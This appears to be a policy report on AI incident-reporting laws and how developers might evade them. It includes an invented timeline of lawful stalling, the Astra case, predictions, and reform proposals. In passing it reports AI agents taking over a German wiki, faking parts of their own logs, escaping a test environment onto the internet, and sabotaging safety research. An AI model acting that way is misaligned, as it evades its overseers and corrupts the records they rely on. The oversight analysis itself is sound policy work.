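When the rival launches on day 22, the developer's managers have to choose between keeping the schedule and taking longer to build safeguards. OpenAI anticipated this choice, writing in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and that it would say so publicly. The invented developer could also let a few large customers use the model early. SB 53 doesn't count this as deployment if they receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so the developer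 wouldn't have to publish its release report yet.

The federal government's testing framework is voluntary, so the developer doesn't have to tell it anything before the launch. If the developer treated the launch as its first release to anyone else, it would have to hand the model over on day 6 to give the government the full 30 days that the framework allows. But it could offer three days or none. The benchmark that decides which models count is classified, so a developer might not know whether its model qualifies. Because the benchmark measures hacking ability, it might miss a model that could help make a biological weapon.

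The developer might still notify the US government. A company that remembers what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6 might report early to avoid losing its product after launch, or stay silent because reporting could delay its launch.

On day 36, California's and New York's laws both require the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. State officials could learn of the danger at the same time as customers. The AI Office should receive a fuller report by then, but if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. The interim version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but the detailed test results can wait until about day 57. If the developer launches in the United States first, it doesn't have to send the AI Office anything until it puts the model on the European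 market.

California's confidential summary of internal-use risk could come as late as day 91. If the test had fallen at a random point in the quarter, the chance of a summary coming due before the launch would have been a little under 40%. SB 53 also expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it has no such provision for these summaries.

| Day | What the developer could do | Kind of erosion | Is it lawful? | Could officials catch it? |
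|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the result preliminary and repeat the test | Delay | Usually | No, because they don't know about the test |
| 8 | Add a condition to the threshold | Narrow reading | Yes, if it publishes the change within 30 days | In the EU by about day 15; in California perhaps only after launch |
| 10 | Let staff use the model widely and call it testing | Relabelling | Doubtful, since the framework must cover extensive internal use | Probably only if an employee speaks up |
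| 22 | Give customers early access as "evaluators" | Relabelling | Only if evaluation is the main purpose | Perhaps, if a customer talks |
| 33 | Offer the federal government three days' access | Delay | Yes | Yes, but they can't compel more under the voluntary framework |
| 36 | Redact key results from the release report | Thin content | Yes, to protect security or trade secrets | Only by obtaining the original, which the developer must keep for five years |
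| 36 | Launch outside Europe first | Delay | Yes | Yes, but it breaks no rule |

An honest developer might take several of these steps for good reasons, so until the launch, officials would have little way to tell it apart from one that was stalling.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

The closest real case went better than the invented scenario. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI told Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. No state law required the announcement.

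Eleven days later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws during one evaluation. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

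OpenAI therefore accepted some delay, partly because of its framework. But it was under unusual scrutiny. It had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach 17 days before the Astra announcement, and 15 states were already demanding an explanation, so it had more to lose if a second secret came out.

The finding was also partly good news for OpenAI, because a model that can find flaws in well-protected software is valuable to the people who defend that software, and OpenAI planned to offer them the model. A chemical maker, by contrast, could not advertise a study showing that its product caused tumours. OpenAI was much slower to tell the public that its agents had taken over a German wiki, an incident that showed a loss of control and did nothing to sell the product. Developers may be quicker to disclose what a model can do than to disclose that they can't control it.

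OpenAI also judged both whether Astra was dangerous and whether its safeguards were adequate. In August it had promised to work with government agencies on testing, but its September announcement included no verdict from any of them. The company was changing its rules while the model was under assessment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it was revising its framework after Astra had neared the critical threshold. The changes OpenAI described made the rules stricter, including new monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, but another company in the same position could have loosened them.

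### How far do the older cases apply?

AI developers lack the powers that presidents cite when they resist reporting laws, and developers sometimes want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring of models during development, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that such rules would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. That gives a leading company a reason to support them, although Kimura thought they might be needed anyway.

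Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could watch them about as closely as it watches nuclear plants. The companies' computers also record much of what a model does. Anthropic could find an incident from January by rereading transcripts in August, which it could not have done if the only evidence had been an engineer's memory. But logs help only if the company keeps them and somebody reads them. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools, and agents in that breach faked parts of their own logs.

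Staff and outside testers can reveal what a company hides, but the law protects them unevenly. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who used it each month and send summaries to directors each quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it became final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, who may know a great deal. Meta's model got onto the internet during a safety test because an independent testing company had set it up wrongly, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

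Victims and rivals also make silence riskier, but mostly after a model has reached the outside world. Hugging Face could detect an intruder in its own systems, whereas no outsider could have detected the test result in the invented case. Fortune (2026) reported that even after the breach, OpenAI did not publicly name the unreleased model that played a key part in it, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

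The short timetable makes this worse. DuPont had to keep its blood tests quiet for about twenty years, but the hypothetical developer needs only five weeks of silence before it can publish a lawful release report. If outsiders had a 20% chance of discovering a secret in any one year, they would have about a 2% chance in five weeks. The fine is a weak deterrent, because even the smallest company that California can penalise for staying silent earns more than $1 million a day.

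Definitions are another weakness of AI reporting. Nuclear operators mostly report physical events, but whether a model's behavior counts as "deception" or "loss of control" depends partly on what the model was trying to do. A developer can also rewrite its own capability threshold while testing a model against it, whereas presidents could not rewrite the word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution.

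Regulators may also lack the knowledge to challenge a company's reading. The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the expertise, and it learned about the faulty alert only after a crash. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies that hold much of the technical expertise, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The pool of experts is small. Since working on the report, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of misconduct, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

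Companies have their own constitutional argument, that a compulsory report is compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on this ground. One required online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful material, and the other required social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech. A duty to hand over test results should be safer, because courts have been more tolerant of rules that require businesses to state plain facts. A duty to explain why a risk is acceptable looks more vulnerable, because it requires the company to give an opinion.

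Federal officials do not reliably favor disclosure either. According to a White House post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The Commerce Department was due to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Officials who want American companies to beat Chinese ones may not welcome a report that could delay a launch, much as members of Congress from the president's party seldom press him when he is late to notify them of military action.

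Yet the same administration pulled Anthropic's model from the market, so it doesn't always support the industry. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes its policy as repeatedly intervening in particular companies without clear rules. For a developer deciding whether to report to Washington, that unpredictability may be worse than strictness, because the developer can't estimate the consequences of an honest report.

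Past reporting duties therefore suggest different outcomes for different AI dangers. When a released model harms outsiders, reporting should work about as well as it does for car crashes, with some omitted details and late filings but few incidents kept entirely secret. When a danger has appeared only in an internal test, the developer's position is much closer to that of the chemical makers. The developer has stronger reasons to hurry than they did, but it also has better records that someone could find later.

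### Seven predictions

These predictions are inferences from the historical cases and the first year of the AI laws, and no study has tested them. They cover the period to the end of 2028, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Confidence | Cases behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep publishing and filing on time, but give less detail about their most worrying results | 70% | War letters that gave no real estimate of duration; the thin reasons for removing inspectors general in 2020 | Release reports with fuller results on dangerous capabilities than those of 2026 |
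| Most public disputes are about whether an event met a definition, not whether a report was late | 85% | "Hostilities"; chemical makers' weighing of evidence; California's decision on Hugging Face | Several cases in which a developer admits that an event was reportable and that it sent nothing |
| The public first hears of most of the worst incidents from victims, researchers or journalists | 60% | Chernobyl; DuPont; the Hugging Face breach and the German wiki | Developers announce most of them first, as Anthropic did in July 2026 |
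| At least one large developer loosens or narrows a threshold while it has a model close to crossing it | 75% | Obama's change of legal basis before the sixtieth day; OpenAI's reading of its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex | Developers near a threshold leave it alone or tighten it |
| Some developers test less, test later or write less down because of reporting duties | 45% | Chemical makers' fear of searching their own files | Illinois's auditors find complete records of tests that went badly |
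| No state obtains a penalty from a developer for failing to report an incident | 75% | The missing penalty for silence in Iran-Contra; decades of unpunished gaps in reports of executive agreements | A judgment or settlement under any of the three states' reporting rules |
| If an AI incident kills people, Congress or one of the three states enacts a broader reporting duty within a year | 75% | The nuclear accident treaty, five months after Chernobyl | A year passes with hearings but no new law |

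The prediction about testing is the least certain. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty applies only when a company makes a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53's internal-use summaries come close to this design. But developers also run tests to improve their products, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach even though the extra computing was expensive. Outsiders would also struggle to notice skipped tests, so the prediction could be true without much evidence appearing.

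The prediction about who breaks the news is only slightly above even odds because the 2026 record is mixed. It also counts only incidents that become known, and if California's allegations against OpenAI are right, many were not announced.

Legislators might also move more slowly after a disaster than the Chernobyl case suggests. Congress took almost five years to rewrite the covert action law after Iran-Contra. A federal AI law would need the support of an administration that has opposed binding rules. A state legislature could probably act faster, but the governor could veto its bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

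## Which designs resist erosion?

The evidence on how to design a notification duty comes mostly from before-and-after comparisons and single cases, and almost every feature that makes a duty harder to evade has a drawback. Still, some features have clearly better support than others. These differences matter now because the incidents of 2026 prompted proposals from California, members of Congress, researchers and AI companies.

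### A wide trigger and a short first report

A duty that covers near misses needs a wide trigger, which can produce more reports than the recipient can handle. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the trigger to the length of the report. The laws could keep their narrow categories for detailed reports and require only a brief notice for a wider set of events, including stolen weights, loss of control, security failures, and unexpected abilities in biology or hacking, even when nobody came to harm. The developer would send the details once it had dealt with the problem, or sooner if officials asked.

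Car crash reporting already has two steps, but Cruise's second report left out the same fact as its first. A follow-up helps more if the recipient can ask questions, so Arnold and Llerena would also give officials investigative powers. They would accept a slower timetable for events like the Hugging Face breach, which seems right for the full account but not for the first notice, because another developer may be running tests with the same fault. Anthropic, for example, searched its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure.

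The fear of a flood of reports comes mainly from banking, where thousands of institutions file millions of them. Very few companies train frontier models. Suppose ten companies each had 80 reportable events a year, the number of times OpenAI allegedly told California it had lost control of its agents. The state would receive 800 notices, or about three each working day. A small team could read them all, but not if the law also covered every attempt by a user to get around a safeguard. Somebody would still have to decide which notices matter, and Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting among the choices California must make early.

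Arnold and Llerena's wording also has a weakness, because the developer judges what counts as "unexpected". An AI law could instead follow the nuclear rules and name facts that anyone can check in computer records, such as a model sending data outside its test environment or a copy of its weights leaving the company's network.

### Reports with nothing in them

A regular report that is due even when nothing has happened lets the recipient tell "no incidents" from "no answer". The State Department and NHTSA currently lack this.

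California requires its agencies to tell the state's technology department every year about any "high-risk" automated decision systems they use. In 2025 they reported none. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes how they reported six a year later, including some they should have declared the first time. An empty report therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, but the 2025 one left a statement on record that a journalist could compare with the next.

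An empty report also means little unless readers know how hard the reporter looked. A developer that checked 1% of its test transcripts and one that checked them all could both truthfully write "no incidents found". The report should therefore give the number of test runs and the share reviewed, and a senior official should sign it, as the EPA required in its amnesty for chemical makers. The paperwork would be trivial for a dozen or so large companies. But only three of 13 companies that a Stanford University group studied in 2025 regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

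The more serious objection is that companies will test less if every test creates something to report. Arnold and Llerena propose a legal minimum for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. They also cite an argument from METR, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, that fixed reporting dates remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. But officials must write minimum standards for a technology that changes every few months, and a company may do only the required tests.

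### Contractors, victims, staff and auditors

Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, gave the first public account of it. On 3 August its chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Requiring victims to report as well would help less than expected, since neither of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed Anthropic's models.

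Test contractors are a better choice. Outside companies had set up the faulty test environments in both Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, and they keep their own records. Nuclear regulation is a precedent, since American suppliers of reactor parts and the plants that buy them have had to tell the NRC about dangerous defects since the 1970s. But a contractor that reports a client may lose that client, so the duty would have to bind every contractor equally. It would also need enforcing. Hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices, but when the FDA inspected 17 hospitals in the mid-2010s, it found that some had not sent the required reports.

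Employees are the other people likely to know. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. No state AI law offers such a reward, and protection from retaliation varies by state. Better protection would bring in some mistaken or malicious complaints, and employees may reveal trade secrets when reporting a danger, so complaints should go to an office that can keep them confidential.

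The value of outside auditors depends on what they audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (June 2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its audits and severe-risk evaluations relied on methods "that do not yet exist". Californian legislators had the same worry in 2025. They delayed SB 53's audits to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and later dropped them.

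Checking whether a company reported its incidents is a much more ordinary job than judging whether a model is safe, which may need methods nobody has. An auditor can take a random sample of logs, look for reportable events, and check whether the company reported each one. This would let the state estimate the share of reportable events that a developer reports, which it currently can't do. The method works only if the auditor chooses the sample, whereas METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days of activity that OpenAI selected.

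Inspectors who work on site see more than visiting auditors, though those at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant still missed a hole growing in the reactor lid. On-site inspectors also cost more and may come to sympathise with the people they work beside.

### Recipients who can use a report

Sending a report to several recipients makes it harder for one office to ignore or misread it. If Ford's officials had briefed only the CIA's supporters in Congress about Angola in 1975, Senator Clark might never have travelled there.

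Notifying several offices raises the risk of leaks, and an AI incident report may describe a security flaw that a thief could use. Developers can send a short notice without technical details to several offices and the full report to one or two. Illinois already requires developers to notify two offices.

Arnold and Llerena worry more about reports that never reach the people who could act on them. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing what developers report about internal use, since the federal government would lead the response to a national security threat. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena would like the United States to use this provision.

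The United States and China may also be setting up an incident-reporting hotline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), praises steps the White House took toward one in September. A hotline lets governments warn each other but, unlike the Chernobyl treaty, does not require them to.

Reports are wasted on a recipient that lacks the staff or the motivation to read them. The FAA held data on thousands of close encounters near Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision. American law partly addresses this problem by requiring the secretary of transportation to answer the National Transportation Safety Board's safety recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for serious AI incidents would require the state to record what it did about each one. The state would need more staff to do this, and officials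 short of time might send form letters.

The body that receives the reports also has to survive a change of government. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major hacks. The Trump administration shut it down in January 2025, while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The National Transportation Safety Board exists by statute and has lasted for almost sixty years.

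### Penalties, protection and changing the rules

Denmark's air traffic controllers and the EPA's amnesty give the best evidence for combining a compulsory duty with lenient treatment of those who report. For AI, a regulator could waive the penalty for the incident itself if the developer reported it on time and had not been reckless. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some reports anonymously and in aggregate, so that none suffers for looking harder for incidents than its competitors. That would encourage candour, but it would also prevent a regulator from seeing whether most incidents came from one company.

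Leniency can't compensate a developer for a delayed launch, so the penalty for not reporting still matters. California's maximum fine is $1 million no matter how late the report is. A developer that misses the deadline has already risked the whole fine, so the fine gives it no further reason to report. A penalty that grows each day, like NHTSA's, gives it a reason to report on day 20 instead of day 300.

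If officials could update a law's definitions, they could close gaps as they find them. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 allowed the attorney general to redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The final law omitted that power, while New York gave its new office a broader power.

But officials can also use such a power to loosen a rule, as NHTSA did in 2025. A legislature could guard against this by letting officials widen the trigger by regulation but requiring legislation to narrow it. Companies would reasonably complain that their duties could then only grow between legislative sessions. Giving each addition an expiry date would address much of that complaint.

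### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Main improvement | Weakness left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Waiting for legislation | Independent checks at every stage; wider incident reporting | Which events developers would have to report |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | Requested in August | Monitoring of models in training and testing | Dangers that stay inside the company |
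| FRONTIER Act | In the House, with weeks left | Near misses reported within 72 hours | No whistleblower protection, investigators or budget |
| Arnold and Llerena | Published suggestions | Wide trigger; details later | The developer judges what is "unexpected" |
| Ziosi and colleagues | Published guidance | Sorting of reports; a stronger assessment industry | Companies still supply most of the evidence |
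| Amodei's plan | An outline, partly in use at Anthropic | Evaluators working inside developers | Who appoints and can remove them |

California's proposals go furthest. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released expert recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The experts also recommended powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom had already signed two laws that would help, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors.

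Officials can learn of an incident only from the developer, and these measures would address that weakness, which is behind most of the others. The announcement is much vaguer about the notification duty, promising to "expand safety incident reporting" without giving a new trigger or deadline. SB 53 also started with a wide trigger, and legislators narrowed it before passage.

The politics are favourable for now. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

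Small companies have the most reason to worry about this plan, because its baseline standards would apply to every AI developer. When Newsom signed SB 53, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it risked "squeezing out startups" and "entrenching the biggest players" (Fortune (2025)). That objection was weak against a four-item incident report from companies that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. It is stronger against mandatory testing for every developer, though the state could answer it by scaling the tests to the size of the model.

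OpenAI made a narrower proposal. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition, as would the case in which one of Anthropic's models took data from a real company's database.

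The takeover of the German wiki would probably fall outside the definition, since nobody has shown that the agents obtained anything confidential. A model's sabotage of its developer's safety research would also fall outside it, as would a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon. The monitoring requirement is the more valuable half of the request, because it would make a developer look for incidents it might otherwise miss. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the company's admission that a model can be dangerous before its release. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and in November the state's own experts were still recommending wider reporting.

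Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The bill comes from one part of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

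Its reporting trigger is better than any state's. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving them outside a test designed to elicit deception, even if no harm resulted. A model breaking out of its test environment would very likely count. The heaviest duties, including continuous assessment by an outside verification organisation, would fall on about five companies, which answers much of the objection about small firms. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

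The bill is weaker on the measures that support reporting. The table of contents of the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists a section on whistleblower protections, but the bill leaves them out. It gives officials no power to demand documents and provides no money for the new office that would receive the reports. Verification organisations must refer an imminent danger to the commerce secretary, but the bill does not require the secretary to act on it.

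The bill would also replace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting with what the Office of Rep. Obernolte calls a uniform national standard. Companies would have one set of rules to follow, but if a court struck down the federal reporting duty as compelled speech, the bill's ban on state rules might remain, leaving no reporting duty at all. The bill would be safer if the ban applied only while the federal duty was in force.

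The FRONTIER Act's prospects are poor in the short run. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Saxena (2026) reported that month, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane expects a national law early in the new Congress.

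Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. The embedded evaluators matter most for reporting. They would have "employee-like access", and Anthropic has already begun working with some. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps across the industry.

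An evaluator who read internal messages and test results every day could have seen OpenAI's warning signs in May. Of the proposals, this comes closest to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for the government, and a plant's owner cannot remove them. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or end the arrangement when it becomes awkward. For evaluators to detect problems independently, the law would have to guarantee their access, pay them from a fund the companies don't control, and require them to report their findings to a regulator. Employees may still write less down if they know an outsider is reading.

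In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the source of these ideas. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leading company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals struggle to meet, and OpenAI's request raises the same suspicion. But a rule can benefit its author and still be good. Its details are a better guide than its source to whether it entrenches large companies. A short report and an annual sample of logs cost a small developer little, whereas a permanent team of evaluators could be a serious expense for one with 50 employees. Officials could start with the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its outside verifiers.
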